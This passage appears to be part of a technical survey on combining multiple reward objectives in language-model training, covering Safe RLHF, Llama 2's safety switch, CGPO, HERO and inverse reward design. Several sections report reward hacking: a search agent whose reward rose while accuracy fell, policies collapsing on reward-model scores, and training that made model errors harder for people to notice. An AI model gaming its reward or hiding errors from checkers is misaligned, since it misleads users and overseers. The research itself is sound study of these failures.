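*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied constrained training to helpfulness and harm. Annotators at Peking University's data partner first marked each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Annotators agreed more often on the separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on one overall preference (61.7%).

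The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings trained a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point arbitrary, so the team added a second loss for each response:

loss = −log σ(s × cost), where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one

A cost of 2 adds a loss of 0.13 if annotators marked the response unsafe and 2.13 if they marked it safe. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it, which makes zero a natural threshold. Harmlessness improved much less when the team used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost.

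Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. These improvements cannot all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round used new annotations and the later rounds added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

A more direct comparison used seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as judge, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adaptive multiplier. The comparison included no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have found a better fixed weight.

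Using limits instead of weights complicates training. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than standard training, because developers must fit two models and then adjust the policy and the multiplier together.

### Requirements that hold only on average

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they applied the limit only to the average cost. This brings back the problem of compensation in another form, because many harmless responses can now offset a few harmful ones. The average behind the medical system's safety factor has the same problem.

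*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods with stricter requirements. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean.

The mathematical guarantees involve another average. In general, they cover the average of the policies and multipliers over the whole of training, while the last policy can still oscillate around the solution. Developers deploy a single policy, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that they cannot average the parameters of a large model in this way. Its alternative is a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold:

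objective = average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − threshold)

With λ = 10, exceeding the threshold by 0.2 lowers the objective by 2, while staying 0.2 below it adds nothing. λ is also set by hand, but unlike a weight in a plain sum, it cannot keep pushing the policy to become more cautious.

### Conditions on each response

A condition can instead apply to every response separately. Meta used a simple one for Llama 2 in 2023. Its technical report describes a safety reward model and a helpfulness reward model, with a switch between them:

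reward = safety score, if the prompt is marked as risky or the safety score is below 0.15
reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

A response that scores 0.10 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.10, and being more helpful would not raise it. If its safety score were 0.20, the reward would be 0.90. Oddly, the switch can also give a safer response a lower reward. If a response scores 0.05 for helpfulness, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 lowers its reward from 0.14 to 0.05.

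At Meta, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to many conditions in *The Perfect Blend*. They criticised the common practice of tuning reward weights by intuition because the results do not carry over to new settings. Their method, constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO), uses a "mixture of judges", some fixed rules and others language models. Each judge checks whether a response satisfies one constraint. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) defines an acceptable response as one that satisfies all the constraints. CGPO trains the policy for high reward under these constraints and limits how far it may drift from the starting model.

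Meta tested CGPO on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with five tasks: conversation, instruction following, mathematics and coding, engagement, and safety. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that CGPO improved on standard methods by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, and by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. These gains do not isolate the effect of the constraints, because each task also had its own reward models, judges and training settings (He, 2024, in Synced).

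### Scores that flatten once they are good enough

A hard switch treats 0.149 and 0.151 as completely different. The transform from Wang and colleagues is a smooth alternative that takes the logarithm of the probability that a response beats a reference. The transformed score rises almost as fast as the original below the reference and flattens above it.

Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. With raw Bradley-Terry scores and a drift penalty of strength 1, training would multiply the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the transform, the factor is about 1.01. People would hardly notice the difference in quality between the two responses, and a learned reward model probably cannot measure it reliably.

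Adding the transformed scores is similar to demanding that a response meet all the requirements, which is why the sum favoured the balanced response in the earlier example. The similarity is weaker when responses fall far below both references, because the curve is almost a straight line there. Gains on one objective can then still offset losses on another, much as in an ordinary sum.

Wang and colleagues found that summing transformed scores worked better than summing raw scores, even with the best of nine fixed weightings. They counted a response as a success only if it exceeded the starting model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum also did better when they skipped reinforcement learning and picked the best of several responses from the starting model. The policy trained on the transformed sum more often had similar scores for helpfulness and harmlessness,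 instead of one high and one low. In separate experiments with one reward at a time, the transform reduced two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

The comparison still relied on some weight tuning. The best fixed weighting in reinforcement learning had a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, so the researchers raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores. The test also favours the transform because it measures only whether a response passes both levels, not by how much.

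### A risk budget against fixed coefficients

In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive multiplier against a range of fixed coefficients. They trained models that answer questions about images and wanted to reduce errors that people have trouble noticing. For example, few people notice when a model wrongly calls a boat wooden, but most notice when it calls a cloudy sky clear.

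Five people had 20 seconds to check each claim. A question's risk weight is 1 minus the share who judged the claim correctly, so an error counts 0.8 if only one person in five judged the claim correctly and 0 if all five did. The policy's risk is the average across questions of this weight times the policy's error rate.

Their method, DAPO-V, builds on DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions on which the responses are all right or all wrong. It maximises correct answers while trying to keep risk within a budget δ. A correct answer earns 1, and a wrong one earns

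−(λ / p) × (1 − a)

where p is the share of questions with human ratings. After each round, the multiplier changes by 0.1 × (recent risk − δ), within limits of 0 and 1. The method estimates risk before DAPO discards any questions, since the discarded ones include those that the policy always gets wrong. It also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would cancel the penalty because all wrong answers to a question receive the same one.

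The researchers tried five fixed coefficients from 0 to 1 in place of λ / p. Each cell gives overall accuracy, then accuracy on the errors that people find hard to notice.

| Model | DAPO | Fixed, 0.5 | Fixed, 1 | DAPO-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.0%, 44.5% | 72.3%, 47.1% | 73.6%, 50.7% | 72.8%, 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.8%, 58.9% | 78.8%, 60.7% | 77.5%, 59.6% | 78.3%, 64.7% |
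| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 77.3%, 56.8% | 77.4%, 57.0% | 78.5%, 63.8% | 79.0%, 65.1% |

DAPO-V did best on the hard-to-notice errors for all three models, and it had the lowest risk. But a fixed coefficient gave higher overall accuracy on the two Qwen models. Pang and colleagues call this a trade-off, not a clear win for the multiplier.

The range of fixed coefficients may also have been too narrow. For two of the models, accuracy on hard-to-notice errors was still rising as the coefficient increased from 0.5 to 1. DAPO-V could go beyond this range, because λ can reach 1 and p is below 1 when some questions have no human ratings. But more pressure did not always help. A budget of zero, under which the multiplier can never fall, lowered this accuracy by 3.1 to 5.1 percentage points.

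In a blind test with the LLaVA model, ten people noticed 70.0% of the original model's errors, 60.0% after DAPO training and 77.2% after DAPO-V training. Training for correctness alone, as DAPO does, had made the remaining errors harder to catch. The test did not include the fixed coefficients, so its results cannot separate the effect of the adaptive multiplier from that of the penalty. All the penalties in this study also shift effort between questions, whereas the coding assistant has to balance helpfulness against safety within one answer.

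### A sum that paid for wrong answers

A requirement can be as simple as getting the answer right first. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward was a fixed weighted sum of five parts. F1 measured the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. Another part rewarded answers that used words from the retrieved passages, and the other three penalised excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

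Each part of the reward counted whether or not the answer was right. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. By then the agent made only about one search per question, and its answers looked well supported. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting responses short and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

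Verma then changed the form of the reward instead of the weights:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (the four other parts)

The factor F1 × σ(F1) works as a gate. It is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose a wrong answer gets 0.4 from the other four parts, and a partly correct one has an F1 of 0.3 but gets nothing from them. Under the plain sum, the wrong answer scores higher, 0.4 to 0.3. With the gate, its score drops to 0 while the partly correct answer keeps its 0.3. GDPO's conditional length reward follows the same principle, since it rewarded only short answers that were also correct.

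According to Verma, the gate stopped the exploitation. But it also switches off the penalties when an answer is completely wrong, so a failed attempt with twenty searches is penalized no more than one with a single search. And if nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays almost closed and the agent learns almost nothing from the other parts of the reward. In such cases, Verma recommends training on examples first or giving partial credit.

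The supporting evidence is uneven. In a later comparison, training without the gate did not collapse but gave worse results, while training on F1 alone collapsed, so the additional rewards were useful. Tests that removed one part at a time were mostly unfinished. Verma also warns that early evaluations used only about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. In a standardised comparison on six benchmarks, the gated agent averaged 28.2% and a published 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 33.9%, though the gated agent scored higher on two of the six.

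### Thresholds are also chosen by hand

One objection is that somebody still has to pick the threshold. Pang's team chose among several risk budgets by comparing their results on a validation set, much as it might have chosen a weight. Moskovitz's team needed ten training runs to find its thresholds.

The usual reply is that people can check a threshold more easily than a weight, as with AdaReward's target of 99% correct format. The risk budget in DAPO-V is less intuitive but still checkable. A budget of 0.1, which worked best on the validation set, would allow errors on one question in eight if four out of five people misjudged each one. On the test questions, the three DAPO-V models had risks of 0.147, 0.112 and 0.118, all above 0.1.

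This advantage depends on calibration, meaning that a score corresponds to a known rate of real outcomes. For example, about 90% of responses with a predicted 90% chance of being safe should be safe. Learned scores are often not calibrated. The helpfulness threshold of −0.6473 in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* has no meaning outside that reward model. Wang and colleagues found that using zero as the reference for every prompt made training worse than using raw scores, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score can differ from prompt to prompt.

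Human labels can give a threshold meaning, but the threshold can still misclassify responses. According to Meta's report, 89% of the responses that fell below Llama 2's safety threshold of 0.15 in a test set were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. The other 45% could receive the helpfulness score on any prompt not marked as risky. In *Safe RLHF*, the first cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly as safe or unsafe. The models for the next two rounds, which included prompts from deliberate attacks, were about 85% accurate.

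A threshold that was accurate at the start of training can become unreliable as the policy and its prompts change. Developers can detect this by having people label a new sample of responses on both sides of the threshold, but that requires more of the human judgement that reward models are supposed to replace.

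## The case for letting outcomes in the environment correct the reward

New human labels can show that a threshold has become unreliable, but for some objectives developers can check more directly by letting the model act and measuring what happens. In the coding-assistant example, script B deletes the right files, while script C crashes on any file name with a space in it. Both score 2 for helpfulness, but C scores 3 for safety and B scores only 2. C therefore ranks above B under every positive safety weight, and setting a minimum safety score cannot put B ahead.

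Methods that use fixed weights, changing weights or conditions all calculate the reward from the same reward model scores. If every reward model gives two responses equal scores, each method rewards them equally. To favour the response that works, training needs a signal from outside the reward models that distinguishes the two. On this view, developers should measure outcomes before they refine the weights.

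### Objectives that no reward measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved that optimisation can deplete a quality that the reward doesn't measure. In the paper's mathematical model, a person values several qualities of the world but can include only some of them in the reward, and all of them compete for limited resources.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. The person values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the reward. Suppose none of the four can fall below 0 and the system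 starts with high diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest true value | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7, 7 | 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest reward | 7.07, 7.07 | 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but the true value peaks at 20 and ends below where it started. Changing the weights would not help. For example, tripling the weight on revenue moves the end point to 9.49 for revenue and 3.16 for engagement, but diversity and well-being still end at 0, and the true value drops to 12.6.

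When the system reaches its highest reward, every unrewarded quality must be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could lower one of those qualities slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and increase its reward. This holds for any reward that rises with each measured quality, and so for any set of positive weights.

A quality at its minimum does little harm if people hardly care about it, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when the damage has no limit. This happens when an unrewarded quality can fall far enough and every large change to the world eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical cause, because each further gain in revenue is worth less or requires giving up more of everything else.

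These results describe where optimisation leads if it continues indefinitely. Language-model training usually stops much earlier and penalises drift from the starting model. Some unmeasured qualities improve along with the measured ones, as when more helpful scripts crash less often. The theorem therefore can't predict how much damage a particular training run will do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy in which the person revises the reward at regular intervals. Each revised reward should include the qualities that add the most value per unit of resources. In the example, a quality at level s adds 1/(2s) per unit. At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two qualities, so the incomplete reward, which includes only revenue and engagement, is the right one. When all four qualities reach 5, they add equal value per unit, and the person should stop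 the system or change the reward.

With small enough steps, this procedure guarantees improvement until the figures are equal. The guarantee assumes that the system never sacrifices an unrewarded quality without gaining in a rewarded one. Without that assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the system off immediately. The person also has to see all four qualities, including the two that the reward omits.

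Adding a reward for every intermediate step is a risky substitute for measuring the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at an intermediate goal or go on to the final one. The final goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can get more reward. If the intermediate goal is even slightly rewarded, the agent can average M/20 by staying there, which is more than it would average by finishing. A small bonus for running searches could have a similar effect on an agent that is supposed to answer questions.

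### Situations the designer did not imagine

A reward can include every objective the designer thought of and still fail in a new situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the designer's reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but only for the environment the designer had in mind.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also contains 5% lava, which the designer never considered. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive through the lava, because the reward doesn't penalize it.

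Inverse reward design works backwards from the written reward to the true rewards that could explain it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward that a robot following the written reward would earn in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The training map has no lava, so a true reward that gives lava −100 explains the written reward as well as one that gives it 0. The robot treats both as possible and chooses the route whose worst outcome is best. If a shortcut through lava is worth 5 when lava is 0 and −95 when lava is −100, and a detour is worth 3 in both cases, the robot takes the detour.

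Robots that planned this way entered the lava much less often than robots that followed the reward literally. This was also true when the robots had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method worked less well when the written reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robots assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of the raw measurements, and it was harder to find such a sum that matched behaviour based on the labels.

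Weights fitted to human comparisons have the same limitation. If no script in the comparisons had to handle a file name with a space, a large penalty for crashing on such names fits the comparisons as well as no penalty does. *Inverse Reward Design* also had to deal with arbitrary zero points. Adding a constant to the features changed the results of worst-case planning, so the planner had to compare each route with a reference. The average feature values from the training environment worked best as the reference.

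Caution can't replace the missing information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot avoids a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava, and they expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) collects more evidence by having designers write a separate reward for each of several environments. It treats each reward as an observation of one true reward. This also combines the rewards without hand-set weights.

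### Outcomes first, scores second

When a program can check the result, the simplest approach is to use its verdict as the only reward, but these programs, called verifiers, also make errors. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several verifiers on 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to check automatically. The best verifier accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

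Their method, HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimization), lets the verifier place an answer in one of two bands and the reward model choose the position within the band:

reward = −α + 2αs, if the verifier rejects the answer
reward = 1 − β + 2βs, if the verifier accepts it

For each prompt, HERO calculates the position s separately for accepted and rejected answers, from 0 for the lowest reward-model score in each group to 1 for the highest. Rejected answers therefore receive rewards between −α and α, and accepted answers receive rewards between 1 − β and 1 + β.

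α + β must be less than 1 to keep the bands from overlapping. If both were 0.6, a rejected answer could earn 0.6 and an accepted one only 0.4. Tao and colleagues allow values up to 1 without stating this condition, but their settings of 0.05 and 0.1 easily meet it.

For the coding assistant, the reward-model score could be helpfulness plus twice safety, and the verifier could run each script. With α and β at 0.1, HERO gives these results:

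| Script | Weighted sum | Works | HERO reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | No | −0.1 | −1.18 |
| B | 6 | Yes | 1.1 | 1.18 |
| C | 8 | No | 0.1 | −0.78 |
| D | 5 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.78 |

B now ranks first, and C, the former winner, becomes less likely. But training also reinforces D because its code works, even though it deletes files without asking. The bands rank working code above everything the reward models measure, including safety. Developers who want safety to come first would need a separate condition for it.

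HERO still contains a fixed weight. When α and β are equal, the reward is the verifier's result plus 2αs, minus a constant, where s is the reward model's score rescaled to between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, this is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.2 on the reward model. The rescaling ensures that the reward model's score can never outweigh correctness.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time. The table shows average accuracy on two tests with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o compared with the correct ones.

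| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

After training on easy-to-check problems, HERO also did best on four tests with easily checked answers, scoring 62.0% against 56.4% for the reward model and 58.3% for the verifier. A weaker model, OctoThinker 8B, gained less from HERO. After the same training, it scored 32.6% on the hard-to-check tests with HERO, 28.7% with the reward model and 30.3% with the verifier.

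Without the verifier, a policy trained only on the reward model's scores for hard-to-check problems collapsed. Its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, but its accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to under 20% at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. The same reward model did not cause a collapse on easy-to-check problems.

The reward model was useful mainly for ranking rejected answers. Grading these while giving all accepted answers the same reward raised accuracy on one hard-to-check test from 62.2% to 68.4%. Some rejected answers are correct but in an unexpected format, and others are partly right. Without grades, the policy also learns nothing from a prompt when the verifier rejects every attempt. A reward model about ten times larger brought no clear improvement.

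HERO also beat ordinary weighted sums, scoring 73.2% on the same test. The sums scored 60.2%, 61.4% and 60.4% with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier, about the same as the verifier alone (61.0%). But Tao and colleagues do not state whether they rescaled the reward model's scores for these sums. Without rescaling, even with weights of 0.9 on the verifier and 0.1 on the reward model, a 10-point difference in the reward model's scores would add 1 point, more than the 0.9 points for a correct answer. A sum with rescaled scores might have done much better.

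#### When every answer fails

If the verifier rejects every answer to a prompt, the reward model alone determines the ranking. How strongly this affects the policy depends on how the algorithm calculates the advantage. If four wrong answers score 2.01, 2.02, 2.02 and 2.05, HERO with α at 0.1 turns these scores into −0.1, −0.05, −0.05 and 0.1.

If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the advantages are −0.075, −0.025, −0.025 and 0.125, which are small compared with about 0.5 and −0.5 in a group where half the answers are correct. If it also divides by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, the advantages become −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. This division cancels α, so the narrow band no longer limits the reward model's influence, and an answer that the verifier rejected gets strong reinforcement.

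Tao and colleagues trained with GRPO but do not state whether they kept its division by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. One of their results suggests that they did not. HERO multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a factor that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The division would cancel this factor, yet accuracy on the hard-to-check test fell from 73.2% to 69.4% when they removed the factor. The test has only 250 questions, though, so chance could explain a difference of that size.

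### Retraining the reward model on outcomes

HERO limits the damage a faulty reward model can do but does not fix the model. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses outcomes to improve the reward model while the policy trains. Its agents take many steps to finish a task, such as changing a setting on a computer. The final result gives little guidance about which steps were useful, so the reward model, itself a language model, judges every step.

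Each step earns

step reward = outcome + λ × average of the verdicts on the step

The outcome is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The reward model judges each step three times, and each verdict is 1 or −1. By default, λ is 1. The verdicts then receive rewards of their own:

verdict reward = step reward × verdict

| Outcome | Verdicts on one step | Step reward | Reward for a verdict of 1 | Reward for a verdict of −1 |
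|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1, 1, −1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | −1.33 |
| Success | 1, −1, −1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Failure | 1, 1, −1 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Failure | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | none given |

In the third row, two of the three verdicts are positive for a step in a failed attempt. The outcome outweighs them, and training makes the negative verdict more likely. With λ at 1, the verdicts can cancel the outcome but not reverse it. A larger λ would let unanimous verdicts reverse it, much as overlapping bands would in HERO.

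The second row shows a weakness of judging single steps by the final outcome. If an agent succeeds despite a useless step, this method penalises the two verdicts that rightly criticise the step. *RLAnything* also proves that enough verdicts will separate steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones, if the reward model is right often enough. With only three verdicts, however, the success rate that the formula guarantees is at most 53%, even for a perfect reward model.

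The system also adjusts the difficulty of the tasks. Another language model makes a task harder if the policy succeeds more than 80% of the time, and easier if it succeeds less than 20% of the time. This helps the policy and also gives the reward model a mixture of successes and failures to learn from. The table shows success rates on tasks similar to those in training, then on different ones. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores.

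| What training updates | Computer use | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4%, 16.1% | 39.0%, 44.9% |
| Policy | 48.3%, 19.8% | 51.1%, 59.3% |
| Policy and reward model | 49.6%, 20.0% | 55.6%, 61.8% |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 52.1%, 21.3% | 60.2%, 63.6% |

Most of the improvement came from training the policy with an unchanged reward model. Retraining the reward model added 1.3 percentage points on similar computer tasks and 4.5 in ALFWorld, and less on different tasks. The reward model's accuracy on individual steps rose from 86.0% to 88.7% in computer use and from 47.0% to 52.4% in ALFWorld, but its judgments still predicted the final outcome correctly only 57.6% and 61.1% of the time, respectively.

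A large improvement in a reward model can produce only a small improvement in the policy. In one coding experiment, the reward model wrote unit tests. Retraining it raised the share of valid tests on one benchmark from 27.8% to 73.3%, but the policy's coding accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%.

Training on both outcomes and step verdicts produced a better computer-use policy than training on outcomes alone. More surprisingly, so did training on the retrained reward model alone. The reward model had itself learned from outcomes, so they are still needed, but the result suggests that developers could measure them for only some of the tasks. That would save work, because people usually have to write a separate checking program for each computer task.

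RLAnything still depends on a hand-set weight, λ, to balance outcomes and verdicts. In ALFWorld, the policy's success rate was 48.0% with λ at 0.25, 54.1% at 1 and 53.3% at 4. Changing λ from 0.25 to 1 raised the success rate more than retraining the reward model did. λ also affects the reward model's training. With λ at 4, the reward model judged steps more accurately than with λ at 1 (57.4% against 55.5%) but predicted outcomes less accurately (60.2% against 62.4%).

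#### Using the environment's reply to each step

Some environments respond to every action, which reduces the need for a learned judge. In ALFWorld, the reply "Nothing happens" usually means that an action was useless, while a reply that begins "You pick up" usually indicates progress. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, turn such phrases into a credit of −1 or 1 for each step. They subtract more if the last few steps all failed or brought no progress. The total credit C then changes how much the step counts:

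new return = return × (1 + λC), with upper and lower limits on the factor

The return is the reward the agent collects from that step onwards, with later rewards counting for less. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method completed 95.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.7% for the best earlier method. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it completed 75.9% of tasks, compared with the earlier method's 78.7%.

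Because the credit multiplies the return, a useful step in an attempt with zero return gains nothing from the environment's reply. Huo and colleagues also set λ, the limits and the balance between the two kinds of credit by hand, and they need a list of good and bad phrases for each environment.

### Judging the weights by the finished policy

Outcomes can also decide the weights themselves. In this approach, an inner loop trains a policy on a weighted reward, and an outer loop measures how well the policy performs the real task and adjusts the weights. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) expressed this as two linked problems for shaping rewards, which are additional rewards that guide a policy towards a distant goal:

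inner loop: find the policy that maximises r + z × f
outer loop: find the weights z for which that policy earns the most r

Here r is the true reward, f is the shaping reward, and z is a weight that can vary with the situation. The outer loop scores weights only by the true reward, so helping the policy collect more of f does not in itself raise a weight's score.

An outer loop that corrects the weights using outcomes in the environment differs from most methods that change weights during training. SAW, for example, would keep giving weight to a reward model with random scores, whereas the outer loop would lower that weight as soon as it detected that the policy performs better without that model.

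The difficulty is estimating how a change in the weights will affect a policy that does not exist yet. According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the 2020 work used calculus to estimate this effect in three ways. Estimating it adds a second level of optimisation to training. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses an evolutionary search and scores each policy in validation environments, to favour rewards whose benefits carry over to new situations.

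Researchers have begun to use this approach with language models. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) searches for weights that spread a reward model's score over the tokens of a response. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a general algorithm for the two loops and applies it to fine-tuning. Two recent studies with simulated robots and cars show the gains and drawbacks more clearly.

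#### Credit for rising with performance

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, build rewards for simulated robots from small programs called modules. A language model writes the modules, each of which rewards one aspect of the task, such as moving towards a target. The total reward is a weighted sum of up to five modules. After each training run, MLREF compares the modules' rewards with the robot's measured performance over the course of training:

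correlation credit = 0.5 × correlation of the levels + 0.5 × correlation of the changes

It calculates each correlation for delays of 0 to 10 steps and keeps the highest, since a reward may take time to affect performance. It then divides each credit by 0.25, takes the exponential, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives each module a share. The module's weight is the average of this share and the one the language model suggests.

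Suppose two modules have correlation credits of 0.8 and 0.3, which give them shares of 0.88 and 0.12. If the language model suggests 0.5 for each, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. MLREF also smooths the credits over successive rounds and gives rarely used modules extra chances. If the new rewards perform clearly worse than the best so far, it returns to the earlier set of modules.

A high correlation doesn't prove that a module helped. If a robot learns to walk because of one module, the value of a second module that rewards staying upright will also rise, and that module will get credit. The weights also multiply the modules' raw values, so a module with large values can still dominate. MLREF leaves this to the language model, which is told to rescale such modules.

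Liu and colleagues compared MLREF with two systems in which a language model rewrites the whole reward program each time. MLREF's average score was 25.2% higher than the better system's on seven locomotion tasks and 6.6% higher on ten manipulation tasks. Results varied widely between tasks, and MLREF came first in four of the locomotion tasks but only two of the manipulation tasks.

On three tasks, Liu and colleagues also let the language model set the weights without the correlation credit. This version averaged 63.9% of the full system's performance. Most of the drop came from a block-stacking task, where the score fell from 0.313 to 0.044, but the full system's score there had a standard deviation of 0.244. On the other two tasks, the version without the credit kept 94% and 84% of the full system's performance.

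MLREF tests three versions of the reward in each of nine rounds. Liu and colleagues repeated this three times, for a total of 81 training runs per task, followed by five longer runs with the final reward. The two competing systems had similar budgets. Liu and colleagues did not use the same number of runs to search for fixed weights, so the study can't show whether the correlation credit is a better use of the 81 runs.

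#### Four weights in a racing game

*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler outer loop at the game company Electronic Arts. A policy had to drive laps as fast as possible without leaving the track. Its reward had four weighted parts, for speed, staying on the road, position across the road and following the track. After each round, OpenAI's o3 model read a summary of the results, including the share of successful laps, and proposed new weights. The researchers then trained a policy to convergence with those weights. A human expert also tuned the weights, using the same information.

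| Round | Success, o3's weights | Success, expert's weights | Expert's off-road penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% | 10 |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% | 20 |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% | 50 |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% | 100 |

o3 improved most after the first set of results and only slightly in later rounds. The expert started worse but found better weights by round 4. Raising the off-road penalty from 50 to 100 then cut the success rate from 93.6% to 26.0%, and more than half of the attempts ran out of time. This drop would be hard to predict from the weights alone. An outer loop can detect it, but the loop has to keep the best policy, not just the latest one.

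The results also varied greatly between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points across five seeds in the expert's last round. A single training run could therefore easily make good weights look bad, so a reliable outer loop has to test each set of weights several times.

The racing study needed six rounds of training for four weights. For a large language model, even six full runs could take too much compute. Developers could search with a small model and transfer the weights to a large one, but the same weights can affect two models differently. In the study of business-process diagrams, tripling the weight on rules severely damaged rule-following in Llama and barely changed it in Qwen. PoEM might also reduce the training needed, by estimating the policy for each set of weights without training it. Developers could then measure outcomes for many estimated policies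 and train only the most promising.

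## Do changing weights beat well-chosen fixed ones?

Finding good fixed weights can take many training runs, so a rule that adjusts the weights within one run would be useful even if it only matched the best fixed ones. Lu and colleagues go further and argue that some of the best trade-offs can't be reached with any fixed weights.

### Trade-offs that no fixed weights favour

Fixed weights can miss some policies on the Pareto front, whatever the weights are. Suppose a developer has three policies whose average scores for helpfulness and safety are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third is on the front, since each of the others is worse on one objective. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the third policy never has the highest total. A front that bends inwards like this is called non-convex.

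But the developer can also toss a coin for each request, using the first policy on heads and the second on tails. The average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which beat the third policy's (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. If such mixtures count as policies, the third policy is no longer on the front, so it doesn't matter that the fixed sum never selects it.

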